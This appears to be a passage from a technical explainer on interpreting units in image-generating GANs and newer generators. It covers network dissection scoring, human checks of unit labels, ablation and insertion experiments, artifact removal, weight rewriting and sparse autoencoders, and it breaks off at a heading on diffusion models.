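Raising the threshold shrinks the mask, so the threshold affects every score. In 2018, the program set the threshold separately for each pair of unit and concept by maximising the information quality ratio, I/H. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a pixel is in the mask reduces the uncertainty about whether it belongs to the concept. H is the total uncertainty about the two together. The ratio is 0 if the mask and concept are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.

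If the image in the table example has 100 pixels, the 30-pixel mask has a ratio of about 0.05. A higher threshold might shrink the mask to 15 pixels, 14 of them on the table. The ratio would rise to about 0.11, so the program would choose the higher threshold even though the IoU would fall to 14/41 ≈ 0.34. The smaller mask misses more of the table, but almost all of its pixels are on the table.

Bau and colleagues (2020) used a simpler rule, in which each unit's mask is the top 1% of its values over all positions and images. The mask is the same for every concept, which makes the method easier to apply to both classifiers and generators. But the rule limits the scores of concepts that cover many pixels. If walls fill 30% of all pixels, a mask that covers 1% of all pixels can have an IoU of at most 0.01/0.30 ≈ 0.03 with "wall", even if every pixel in the mask is on a wall.

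Both papers also set a minimum score for accepting a label. In the 2020 paper, the IoU had to be above 0.04, so under the 1% rule no concept that filled more than a quarter of all pixels could be a label. In the 2018 paper, the IoU had to be above 0.05. When the researchers counted the units that matched each class, they also required the mask and the segmentation to agree on more than 75% of pixels.

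Each of the 2018 conditions rules out poor matches that the other would allow. A unit that is active everywhere has an IoU of 0.20 with a ceiling that fills a fifth of the image, but it agrees with the segmentation on only 20% of pixels. A unit that is never active agrees with the segmentation on 99% of pixels for a lamp that fills 1% of the image, but its IoU is zero. The 30-pixel mask in the 100-pixel table example has an IoU of 0.40, but it would fail the 75% condition because it disagrees with the segmentation on 30 pixels.

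These thresholds are low. If a mask and an object are the same size, an IoU of 0.05 means that they share less than a tenth of their area, and even an IoU of 0.34 means only about half. A label therefore gives the known concept that best fits the unit, and the fit may be loose.

Some researchers would avoid a single threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues compared measures on units whose correct labels they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. Correlation, which uses the unit's exact activity instead of only whether it passes a threshold, ranked correct labels above wrong ones more reliably than IoU did (0.88 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect). They suggest that a threshold discards useful information and that no single threshold works well for all units.

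### What the units match

One unit in layer 3 of a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables varied in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, so Bau and colleagues conclude that all they had in common was being tables. A unit in layer 4 of a living-room generator matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29. Of the 512 units in the dining-room layer, 31 matched tables and their parts, while 65 units in the living-room layer matched sofas.

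A network could spread each concept over all its units, so single units might not match anything. Bau and colleagues tested this on a classifier in 2017 by replacing the 256 units of one layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures contained the same information, and a suitably adjusted network could use them equally well, but they matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. In that classifier, at least, single units were much easier to name than arbitrary combinations.

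The concepts that units match depend on what the generator has learned to draw. Kitchen generators have units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools. A conference-room generator has separate units for people's heads and bodies.

The matches also depend on the layer, with units in the middle layers matching objects and units in the late layers matching materials, edges and colours. The variety of matched objects peaked in layers 4 to 6 of the living-room generator and at layer 5 of the kitchen generator. Bau and colleagues found the opposite in a scene classifier, where most object units were in the last layers. This makes sense because a classifier can use objects to identify the type of scene, while a generator must determine the objects early enough for later layers to render them.

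*Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis* (2019) reports a similar order in StyleGAN, a later type of GAN. Its early layers set the layout of a room, its middle layers set the objects, and its late layers control the colour scheme and attributes such as lighting. This evidence comes from measuring how activity in each layer affects the picture, so it does not depend on matching masks to objects.

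Layer 5 of the kitchen generator had 19 units that matched whole objects, 41 that matched parts, one that matched a material and six that matched colours. In the classifier's last convolutional layer, more units matched whole objects than parts. This may mean that a generator builds a kitchen from smaller pieces than a classifier needs to recognise one.

But the scoring rule also favours parts. If ovens fill 8% of all pixels, a mask covering 1% of pixels can score at most 0.125 for "oven", but up to 0.25 for "top of oven", which is half the size. The top, bottom, left and right halves of objects make up most of the 1,452 parts on the 2020 list, so a "part" may be half an oven rather than something with its own name, like a door or a handle. The rule cannot explain the whole difference, because the researchers used the same threshold and concepts for the classifier.

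More realistic generators tended to have more units that matched an object, part or material. Bau and colleagues compared three versions of a generator called Progressive GAN. The second version gave the discriminator a measure of how varied each batch of images was, so that it could detect a generator that kept making similar pictures. With this change, units matched over 40% more types of object, part and material. The third version also rescaled the activity at every pixel, which increased the number of matching units by another 19%. Similarly, as a bedroom generator trained, more of its units matched objects, and the average IoU rose.

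Part of this trend may come from the segmentation network, which is better at finding a bed in a realistic picture than in a distorted one. Bau and colleagues say that dissection is not meant for ranking GANs by quality.

### Active before the object exists

The table unit in layer 3, like the lampshade unit, is active before there is an object to detect. If it is active and no table appears, the later layers have combined its activity with that of other units and produced something else. In a classifier, by contrast, it is an error for a unit that usually matches tables to be active on an empty floor.

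A good match also does not show what the unit contributes. A unit that matches tables might help to draw them, or it might carry other information that is usually present where the generator is about to draw one. Only a causal test can distinguish these two possibilities.

### Do people agree with the labels?

The main test with people covered all 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator. For each unit, five to nine online workers looked at the images that activated it most and described the highlighted patches in one or two words. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as interpretable if at least half of its descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace", and 201 units met this criterion.

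Dissection gave a confident label to 154 of the 201 units that people had labeled. In 104 cases, it gave the same word that people had used. Most of the others were close, such as "ottoman" where people wrote "sofa", or "painting" where they wrote "picture". Another group of workers then judged whether the labels were accurate. Most of them accepted 149 of the 154 labels from dissection and all 201 of the labels that people had written.

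The acceptance rate was 97%, but only for units that people could name and dissection could label. Of all 201 units that people could name, dissection found an acceptable label for 149, or 74%. The test also does not show whether dissection's labels are good for the other 311 units, on which people did not agree. Those units may do something that has no short name, or people may have used different words for the same thing.

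The 74% is close to an earlier result for AlexNet, an early image classifier. In 2017, Bau and colleagues asked people to judge labels for the interpretable units in five of its layers. People accepted 37% of the labels in the first of these layers and 71% in the last. They accepted 76% to 91% of the labels that other people had written for the same units.

The first layer scored low because early units match lines, colours and textures, and the list of concepts had few good words for them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) also describes a unit in a later layer that people called "windows" and the program called "chequered". Both words could fit a grid of window panes, so asking people to name a unit does not always produce a single correct answer.

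A more serious weakness of all these tests is that people saw only the images that activated a unit most. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall. In the pet example, people who saw the two dogs and the cat would accept "animal" as readily as "pet". They also could not tell whether the label fits the unit's weaker activity.

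Fully checking one label for one unit would mean asking people about every image in a large collection, which Oikarinen and colleagues estimate would cost about $600. They reduced the cost to 72 cents by choosing 90 especially informative images, correcting for the uneven selection, and combining people's ratings with a computer's estimate of whether the concept was present. They tested the method on classifiers, but it should also work for generated images.

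### The sofa unit that mostly matched ceilings

Most workers rejected five of dissection's 154 labels. These cases show that a unit's most active images may not represent its behavior over a larger sample. People called one unit "sofa" because most of the highlighted patches in its 20 most active images were on sofas. Dissection called it "ceiling" because, over 1,000 images, its mask covered ceilings much more often.

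Bau and colleagues count this as a failure of dissection, but the program's label was based on far more evidence than the people's. "Sofa" describes the unit's strongest activity and "ceiling" its more usual activity. Neither word fully describes the unit, and a method that keeps only the best match cannot report both. Such a unit may be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated concepts.

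Labeling different levels of activity separately is one way to keep more of the information. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, divide each classifier unit's activity into five ranges and find a label for each range. Their labels can also combine up to three concepts, as in "cat or dog". For the living-room unit, this method might give "sofa" for the highest range and "ceiling" for a lower one.

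### Concepts that are not on the list

Another 47 of the 201 units had a name that people agreed on but no confident label from dissection. One of them was active on the white bands at the top and bottom of letterboxed images, which the generator had learned to copy from its training data. People saw the pattern immediately, but the segmentation network had no concept for it. Even the 2020 version, with around 1,800 concepts, did not cover these bands, because its concepts were all objects, parts, materials or colours.

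A concept missing from the list is harder to notice when the unit gets a related label than when it gets none. La Rosa and Gilpin describe a classifier unit that seemed to match shops and shop windows. Neither concept was on their list, so the program chose "trade name", probably because shops often have signs. That label's IoU was 0.093, which would have passed the cut-offs in either GAN paper.

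They use a segmentation network that accepts any word a user types. When they added the missing words, the program included them in the label and the IoU rose. A bad suggestion does little harm, because the program ignores concepts that match the unit less well than those it already has. But someone still has to think of the right word, and the segmentation network has to recognise what it refers to. La Rosa and Gilpin say current networks recognise patterns poorly, so adding "letterbox" might not have helped.

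A poor list of labels can also score well if its words are general. In a test with 100 people, La Rosa and Gilpin compared labels for a bird classifier from their own method with labels from a fixed list that included "bird" but no species. People rated the fixed list's labels as fitting the highlighted patches better (3.83 against 3.32 out of 5), but "bird" was hard to fault because every picture contained one. They rated the more specific labels from La Rosa and Gilpin's method as much more relevant to telling birds apart (4.30 against 2.59).

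Another solution is to let people describe units in their own words. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) collected three descriptions for each of 8,736 units in two versions of BigGAN, an image generator. One of these units matched "sea life". For classifiers, the paper found that a program trained on such descriptions agreed with people better than dissection did. The paper also reports a unit for splashes of water, a concept with no clear equivalent on the fixed lists. Free descriptions are more expressive, but someone must decide which pixels a phrase like "sea life" covers before it can be compared with a mask.

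### When the segmentation network is wrong

Dissection takes the segmentation network's labels as the correct account of what is in the picture, but that network makes many mistakes. On its standard test, the network used in 2020 had an average IoU of 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. These averages include many rare concepts, so it may do better on common ones such as beds and sofas. Its mistakes will often lower a unit's score, since even a unit that followed the outline of every lamp exactly would lose points wherever the network missed a lamp.

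Segmentation errors can also create false labels. Bau and colleagues dissected an older type of GAN that produced distorted bedrooms, and found units that seemed to match "sky", "ground" and "building". The segmentation network was trained on real photographs and could not label the distorted images correctly.

The researchers removed these false labels by ignoring every unit whose most strongly activating images had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 55 or more. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real photographs. The filter also excludes the units involved in a generator's worst images, which may be the units someone most wants to understand.

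A high IoU does not rule out this kind of error. When La Rosa and Gilpin tested a bird classifier on photographs of rooms and streets, one unit matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, nearly as high as that of the table unit in the dining-room generator. The classifier had been trained only on birds, so the match was an accident of testing it on other kinds of pictures. Such accidents are less likely with a generator, which makes its own pictures, but those pictures may still differ from the ones used to train the segmentation network.

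### Windows without the window unit

Even a correct label can give a misleading idea of how a generator works. Unit 314 in the kitchen generator matched parts of windows. To test how well the unit predicted large windows, Bau and colleagues took 800 generated kitchens in which windows filled more than 5% of the picture and 800 in which they did not. Predicting a large window whenever the unit's highest activity passed a fixed level was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

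Unit 314 is clearly related to windows, but the generator often drew large windows while the unit was inactive. Bau and colleagues suggest that other units may have produced them. The label "window" means only that windows tend to appear where the unit is active. A reader might wrongly infer from it that switching the unit off would give a kitchen without windows. The same caution applies to each of the 65 sofa units in the living-room generator, since a sofa could easily appear while any particular one of them was inactive.

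## Switching units off and on

Researchers check a unit's label by changing the unit's activity, keeping the rest of the layer the same, and looking at the new picture. For example, dissection might label a unit "tree" because it is active just above patches of grass, where trees often stand. If later layers use the unit only to draw the edge of a lawn, switching it off would change the lawns and leave the trees as they were.

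### Forcing units off and on

Bau and colleagues set out this test for GANs in 2018. They choose a set of units U and a set of grid cells P, and split the layer's activity into two parts: the values of U at P, and everything else. The later layers f then produce three versions of the same picture:

- the original, x = f(values of U at P, everything else)
- the picture after ablation, x_a = f(0, everything else)
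- the picture after insertion, x_i = f(k, everything else)

Ablation sets the chosen units to zero, and insertion sets each one to its own fixed high value, k. For doors, k is the unit's mean activity in the cells where the generator draws doors, weighted by how much of each cell a door covers. The latent vector and the network's weights stay the same, so any difference between the pictures comes from the changed units.

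The average causal effect of U on a concept c is

δ = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

where s_c is 1 wherever the segmentation network finds the concept and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over many images and places. Suppose trees normally cover 10% of the pixels. If they cover 24% with the units forced on and 5% with the units forced off, the effect is 0.24 − 0.05 = 0.19. Bau and colleagues divide this by the concept's normal share, which gives 1.9 here, so that they can compare rare objects with common ones.

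The single number does not separate the effect of switching units off from the effect of switching them on. Another set of units might give 20% when on and 1% when off. Its effect would also be 0.19, but it would be much better at removing trees. It is therefore useful to report removals and insertions separately, as the papers on GANs mostly do.

### Searching for the right set

An object usually depends on several units, and there are about 4 × 10^35 ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to try one by one. The 2018 method instead gives each unit a weight α between 0 and 1 for how strongly to force it. Partial ablation multiplies the unit's activity by 1 − α, and partial insertion does the same and then adds αk. If a unit has an activity of 4, a k of 10 and an α of 0.25, its value is 3 after partial ablation and 5.5 after partial insertion.

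Because the weights vary smoothly, a program can improve them in small steps, much as training improves a network. It looks for the weights that minimise

−δ + λ‖α‖

where ‖α‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the program could force the whole layer to the values it has where trees appear. That would certainly produce trees, but it would not tell anyone which units were responsible.

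The search starts by setting each unit's weight to its IoU with the concept, as measured in dissection, divided by the highest IoU of any unit, so the best match starts at 1. Most places in a church picture could never contain a door, so the program concentrates on informative ones. Half of these already contain the object, and the other half would gain it if every unit were set to k. Finally, the program keeps the 20 largest weights and sets the others to zero, so that all objects and generators are compared using the same number of units.

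In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues took the 20 units with the highest IoU instead of searching. This is faster, but it can miss a unit that helps draw trees even though its activation doesn't match their outline.

### What ablation removes

Ranking units by IoU found some that affect the generator's output. When Bau and colleagues zeroed the 20 best-matching tree units in layer 4 of a church generator, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3% over 10,000 random images. The buildings remained, and the images looked about as realistic as before. These units help produce trees, but nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must be able to produce trees too.

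The new picture showed plausible walls and windows where a tree had covered part of a church. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had computed more of the building than it needed for the original picture. They may be right, but the later layers may instead have used the walls on either side to fill the gap, producing the hidden wall only after the tree was removed. Measuring the building units at the tree's location in the original picture would help decide between the two explanations.

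Switching off units removes some kinds of objects more completely than others. In a conference-room generator, the 2018 paper switched off a different set of 20 units for each kind of object and measured the result on 1,000 images. This removed most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs became smaller or sparser and rarely disappeared.

Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as the conference tables. In some scenes the windows shrank, or the generator replaced them with something similar, such as a painting. Bau and colleagues suggest that how easily an object can be removed depends on how optional it is in the training photographs. Conference rooms nearly always have chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows.

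Chairs and tables may be harder to remove than curtains simply because they are spread over more units, so ablating a fixed set of 20 removes less of them, however optional they are. The living-room generator had 65 units that matched sofas, for example, so a set of 20 would cover less than a third of them. Ablating larger sets would test this explanation, as long as the researchers also checked for damage to the rest of the room.

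### The same door units in different places

To insert a door, the researchers forced 20 door units on in a single cell of layer 4. If the cell was on a building, a door appeared with a size, angle and material that suited the wall. The project page by Bau and colleagues shows the same units producing a heavy door in a large stone wall and a small curtain across the entrance of a hut. If the cell was on an existing door, that door became bigger.

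The same values usually produced nothing in the sky or on a tree. The 2020 paper tested every cell in 10,000 images and found that doors were easiest to add where there was already a window and almost impossible to add in those two places.

These results count against the idea that the generator only reproduces memorised pictures. The 20 units roughly encode the presence of a door at a location, and the later layers determine its details from the surroundings. The results also show that the generator has learned a relation between doors and buildings, since the same change to the units has different effects in different places.

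Bau and colleagues measured how much inserting a door changed the activity of each later layer, relative to that layer's normal activity, to see where the change gets lost. The effect of the small change in layer 4 grew from layer to layer, peaking at layer 12, but it grew much less near trees and sky than near buildings. The later layers therefore suppress the door there, but these measurements do not show which units do this or how.

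Forcing door units on in the sky may fail to produce a door for at least two reasons. Activity that represents sky might cancel the activity that represents a door, or the later layers might be able to draw a door only when building units are active in the same place. Forcing door and building units on together in the sky would help tell these explanations apart. If a door appeared, the missing building activity would be the better explanation.

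Generators also learn relations between objects that are far apart. In a kitchen generator, switching on window units adds a window to the wall and a reflection to a shiny table on the other side of the room. An experiment described below reversed this relation.

### Switching off artifacts

An artifact is a visual defect, such as a smear across a wall. To find units that cause artifacts, Bau and colleagues took a sample of 1,000 images and looked at the ten that most strongly activated each of the 512 units in layer 4. In about ten minutes, a person could pick out 20 units whose images had obvious artifacts. The researchers then set those units to zero.

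They measured the result with FID, on which a lower score means the generated images are closer to real photographs. FID is computed by passing real and generated images through an image-recognition network and comparing the averages and spreads of the numbers it produces. If the network produced only one number per image, FID would be the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. For means of 5 and 3 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, that is 4 + 1 = 5.

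| Change to the generator | FID | How often raters preferred the changed image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artifact units off | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units off | 43.17 | 49.9% |

In the control, zeroing 20 random units neither improves the pictures nor noticeably harms them.

However, the FID scores come from 10,000 images chosen because the artifact units were highly active in them. They cannot be compared with ordinary FID scores, which use random output, and they do not measure how much a typical picture improves. Bau and colleagues write that the change "beats state-of-the-art GANs", but the scores support only the narrower claim that it repairs pictures in which these units are highly active.

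They also automated the choice of units. For each unit, a program selected the 10,000 of 200,000 images that activated the unit most and computed their FID. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, ten were also on the list that people had made by eye.

Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, tested the automatic method on three generators. They used 1,000 images from each that people had labelled as defective. They also tried a method closer to dissection, which treats "defect" as a concept. A classifier trained on 2,000 hand-labelled images marks the defective region of each picture, and a unit's score is its average IoU with those regions. The FID scores were:

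| Units switched off or scaled down | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units whose top images had the worst FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units that overlapped most with defects | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| The same score, used to scale units down in several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Images without defects, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

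The 2018 method improved the churches and bedrooms but made the faces worse. One reason may be that it selects some harmless units. In the church generator, a unit with the fifth-worst score was most active in pictures that looked natural. Unlike in the earlier test, switching off random units also harmed the output of all three generators, so it isn't safe to assume that a layer can always lose some units without damage.

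Several units can contribute to the same defect. Switching off the top 20 units from either method did not remove a particular texture error, but switching off 15 units picked by hand for that error did. Switching off more units is not a general solution. In one picture, it shrank a stain but also degraded the trees and the church.

Tousi and colleagues therefore scaled units down instead of zeroing them. They multiplied the activity of the worst 20% of units in the early layers by 0.9 × (1 − the unit's defect score), so a unit with a score of 0.5 kept 45% of its activity. Human raters judged about half of the resulting pictures free of defects and most of the others improved. Even this method had side effects, such as removing a person's glasses along with a flaw in the background or changing the angle of a face.

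### Painting with units

The program GANPaint lets a user paint a dome onto a church. Its brush switches on the 20 units for the chosen concept, and its eraser sets them to zero. The tool gives people control over a picture, within the limits the generator has learned.

At first the tool worked only on generated pictures. To edit a photograph, a program has to find internal activity that makes the generator reproduce it, and the generator can rarely do so exactly. A church generator, for instance, leaves out the people and cars. In *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020) therefore adapted the generator to each photograph. They kept the early layers, which lay out the objects, and trained small corrections to the later ones until everything outside the edited area matched the original. This took up to 30 seconds per edit.

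Raters preferred these edits to those of the unadapted generator, which won 37.4% of comparisons. They preferred them only slightly to those made with an older technique for blending the new object into the photograph, which won 47.2%. In one failed edit, a user tried to erase all the chairs from a room, but distorted shapes like chair legs stayed behind. This is consistent with the conference-room result, in which ablation made chairs smaller but rarely removed them.

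### Rewriting a layer's rule

Switching units off and on changes their activity but not the network's weights. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed the weights themselves, so that every future picture would follow a new rule. For example, they made a generator of church pictures draw trees growing from the tops of towers.

They treat a layer as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. A key k is the list of activities arriving at one position, which might mean "top of a tower". The value v is the pattern that the layer produces in response. If W is the layer's table of weights, then v = Wk. To give the key k* a new value v* while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible, the method uses

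W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where C summarises how the numbers in all the keys vary together, and Λ is whatever amount makes the new pair come out right.

A small example shows why C is needed. Suppose the key for domes is (1, 0), the key for walls is (1, 1), and the weights are (3, 2). The layer returns 3 for domes and 3 + 2 = 5 for walls. A user wants domes to return 7. Raising the first weight by 4 would do that, but would also change walls from 5 to 9. For these two keys, C⁻¹k* is (1, −1), and adding four times this to the weights gives (7, −2). Domes now return 7 and walls still return 7 − 2 = 5. A real layer has too many overlapping keys to preserve every other output exactly, so the method minimises the total squared error instead. Real layers also do more than multiply by weights, so a program finds Λ by trial and improvement. It still changes the weights only along the direction C⁻¹k*.

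Users don't need to know this mathematics. To put hats on horses, a user copies a rider's helmet, pastes it onto one horse's head, and marks the heads of a few other horses to show where the rule should apply. The update takes about eight seconds.

In a test on 10,000 church images, the method turned 92% of dome pixels into spires, compared with 41% for ordinary retraining of all the weights. It also changed the rest of the picture much less than retraining did. When the method replaced domes with trees, only 49% of dome pixels changed as intended. Raters found the unmodified churches more realistic than the ones with new spires 63.8% of the time.

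Bau and colleagues also compared rewriting with ablation directly. Their church generator had learned to draw text like the watermarks on stock photographs. They marked the text in ten images, found the 60 units most closely correlated with it, and counted visible watermarks in 1,000 images:

| Change to the generator | Text in the middle | Text at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units off | 0 | 6 |
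| 60 units off | 0 | 4 |
| Layer rewritten | 0 | 0 |

Switching off 60 units also distorted the buildings. Rewriting the model removed all the text and changed little else, although its target was one example where switching off units had successfully removed the text. Watermarks therefore seem to correspond more closely to one pattern across many units than to any set of whole units.

In the same paper, the researchers reversed the relation between windows and reflections. They took 15 pairs of kitchens that differed only in whether they had bright windows, swapped the bright tabletops with the dim ones, and changed the weights of one layer along a single direction. Adding a window then made the reflections weaker. This is stronger evidence about a learned relation than the door insertions, because the researchers changed the relation itself and predicted the result.

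A successful edit does not prove that the rule was stored in the edited layer. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites a finding that, in language models, the layer where a fact seems to be located is not necessarily the best one to edit. Rule editing is still useful when the location does not matter. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) extended it to classifiers, and *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that fails on cars with wooden wheels until someone edits the rule.

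### Is zero a fair replacement?

The effect of switching off a unit depends on what replaces its normal activity. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, since nothing in training makes it neutral. A tree unit may often be near zero where there are no trees, so zeroing it probably gives the later layers a familiar input. A unit that is active everywhere, such as one for overall brightness, might never be near zero in normal use. If zeroing it ruins the picture, the cause may be the unfamiliar value rather than the loss of the unit's information.

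Insertion can have the same problem. The 2018 experiments set each unit to its average activity for doors, but the 2020 version set each to its top 1% threshold, which may be unusually high for 20 units at once. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) note that a large forced value can push later units to their limits and create artifacts. They call a change faithful if the original generator could have produced the resulting picture.

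Their alternative is to generate two pictures and replace the activity of some units in the first with the real activity of the same units in the second. In face generators, they grouped the units by which part of the picture each one affected, and found three groups that roughly controlled the face, the hair and the background. Swapping one group, for instance, transferred someone's hair and left most of the face unchanged. The copied values occur together naturally, but they may still be unnatural in combination with the rest of the first picture. In BigGAN, mixing a koala with a teddy bear produced a teddy bear in a tree.

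Unnatural activity could also produce the expected result for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activity outside its normal range. This is sometimes harmless, but it can activate a pathway that the network does not normally use. Forcing a unit on might then add a door through a pathway that the network does not use for ordinary doors. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers disagree about how common this is in practice.

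A good comparison is the best protection against mistaking general damage for a specific effect. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared attention heads, which are parts of a language model, with 1,000 random sets, using examples that had played no role in choosing the heads. Five heads had effects well beyond those of the random sets. The results also depended on how the heads were switched off. A natural but mistaken method, which zeroed the numbers after the heads' outputs had been mixed, produced a top five that shared no heads with the correct method's. The artifact repair is more convincing because it had a random control. For the trees, the main reassurance is that the buildings survived, since general damage would have affected them too.

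### When other units make up the loss

Ablation can also make a unit look less important than it is. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a language model with its output for a different prompt. A later layer then contributed more to the answer, partly making up for the lost contribution. The model had not been trained with random parts switched off, so such training can't explain this effect.

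Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some later parts of a model were already working against the ablated part, rather than compensating for its removal. Suppose one part adds 10 points to the right answer, and a later part reacts by subtracting 3, leaving 7. Removing the first part also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 7, and ablation understates the first part's contribution of 10. In four language models, 68 of the 81 later directions they tested responded in proportion to the earlier part's signal, and 52 of those worked against it.

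Either explanation could apply to image generators, whose later layers also respond to earlier ones, but these experiments used only language models. Image generators have a simpler kind of spare capacity, since the kitchen generator could draw large windows while its window unit was inactive. So if switching off a set of units fails to remove an object, that is weak evidence that the units do nothing. Removing the object is better evidence that they contribute, provided that switching off random sets doesn't have the same effect.

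Information that seems to have been removed may still be present. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a simple program to read a quantity from a layer's activity, then deleted the direction the program relied on. In every case tested, a newly trained program could read the quantity from the remaining activity as accurately as before. More thorough erasure showed that the task depended mostly on some layers that had looked unimportant. Applying the same check to the church generator would show whether the activity left in layer 4 still reveals where the trees were going to be. If it does, that could explain why nearly half of the tree pixels survive.

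Units can also serve several concepts. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) located the units that responded to each of 40 concepts in Stable Diffusion. Some pairs of concepts from different categories shared as much as 71% of their combined units. Zeroing the units for one of those concepts could easily damage the other, so the paper recommends adjusting their weights instead.

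## Features in newer image generators

Switching off 20 tree units left nearly half of the church generator's tree pixels in place, and in Stable Diffusion some pairs of unrelated concepts shared most of their units. A generator can therefore spread one concept over many units, and a unit can be polysemantic, meaning that it contributes to many concepts. In either case, a single unit's label gives an incomplete description. Researchers studying newer generators now mostly look for combinations of units that correspond to single concepts.

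*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) describes two units in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that seem polysemantic. One channel was most active for pictures of dogs, cats and bears, and pictures generated to activate it strongly were a jumble of eyes, noses, paws, fur and feathers. The other gave butterfly-like shapes at one denoising step and noise at others. The animal channel could have one broad meaning, "parts of animals", so whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends partly on how narrow a concept has to be.

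The usual explanation is that a layer may have only about a thousand units, while photographs contain many thousands of kinds of things. Any one picture contains only a few of them, so the network can represent each kind with its own combination of units and reuse the same units in other combinations. Researchers call this superposition.

### One channel per attribute

Single channels still worked surprisingly well as controls in StyleGAN2, a GAN from 2019. It turns the latent vector into a second list of 512 numbers, and that list into 9,088 style parameters. Of these, 6,048 each turn one channel up or down over the whole picture, and the rest affect how the network converts its activity to colours. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) found the part of the picture each parameter affects most and compared it with a segmentation of the same picture. In a generator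 of faces, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels consistently affected one region, such as the hair or mouth. Separate channels controlled whether an ear was visible, what shape it had and whether it wore an earring.

To find the style channel for an attribute such as grey hair, Wu and colleagues measured how far each channel's value was from its normal average in faces that had the attribute. They ranked the channels by the average distance divided by its spread. For example, a channel that averages 3 standard deviations above normal in grey-haired faces, with a spread of 0.5, scores 6. They then tested the top 30 channels by changing them one at a time and looking at the results.

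Of 26 attributes, 16 had at least one channel that controlled only that attribute. The researchers found a single channel each for grey hair, black hair and gender, and several for fringes and receding hairlines, each producing a different style. They found none for the other ten, which included looking young, being chubby and having high cheekbones. Youth affects the skin, the hair and the shape of the face, which is probably why no single channel controls it. Scenes were harder than faces, since only 8% of the channels in a bedroom generator consistently affected one region.

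An attribute without its own channel may still have a direction, which specifies how to change many numbers together. For example, a direction of (0.6, 0.8) in a layer with two units means raising the first unit by 0.6 for every 0.8 added to the second. Researchers already had directions for face attributes in 2020, but one method needed about 10,000 examples with the attribute and 10,000 without. Using these directions also had more side effects than changing single channels. Adding lipstick with one direction sometimes turned the face into a different person's.

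### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder finds a large list of directions without being told what to look for. It is a small network that researchers train on the activity of one layer of a finished generator, which they leave unchanged. Its input h is the activity of all the layer's units at one position in the picture. An encoder turns h into a list of coefficients s, one for every feature, and a decoder adds the features up in those amounts to produce a reconstruction ĥ:

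s = σ(W_enc(h − b) + b′)

ĥ = W_dec s + b

Each column of the table W_dec is one feature, b and b′ are learned offsets, and σ sets negative coefficients to zero. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖s‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the coefficients times a penalty λ, which pushes most of them to zero. Many recent autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients.

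Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has learned three features: fur (1, 0), wood (0, 1) and metal (0.6, 0.8). The first unit is active for fur and metal, and the second for wood and metal, so neither can be labeled with a single feature. At one position the activity is (3, 4.1). A simple encoder multiplies this by each feature, which gives 3 for fur, 4.1 for wood and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.1 = 5.08 for metal. If the encoder keeps only the largest value, the decoder returns 5.08 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (3.05, 4.06), with a squared error of about 0.004.

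Fur and wood together would reproduce the activity exactly, but with λ = 0.1 their loss would be 0.1 × 7.1 = 0.71, compared with 0.004 + 0.1 × 5.08 ≈ 0.51 for metal alone. The autoencoder therefore represents the activity as metal, even if the picture shows fur on wood at that spot. Its output is only as reliable as the assumption that few features are active at once.

The result is a short list of active features for each position. Like a unit, each feature has a map over the picture, so researchers can see where it is active or force it on and off. A person or a program still has to name the features.

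### What changes in a diffusion model

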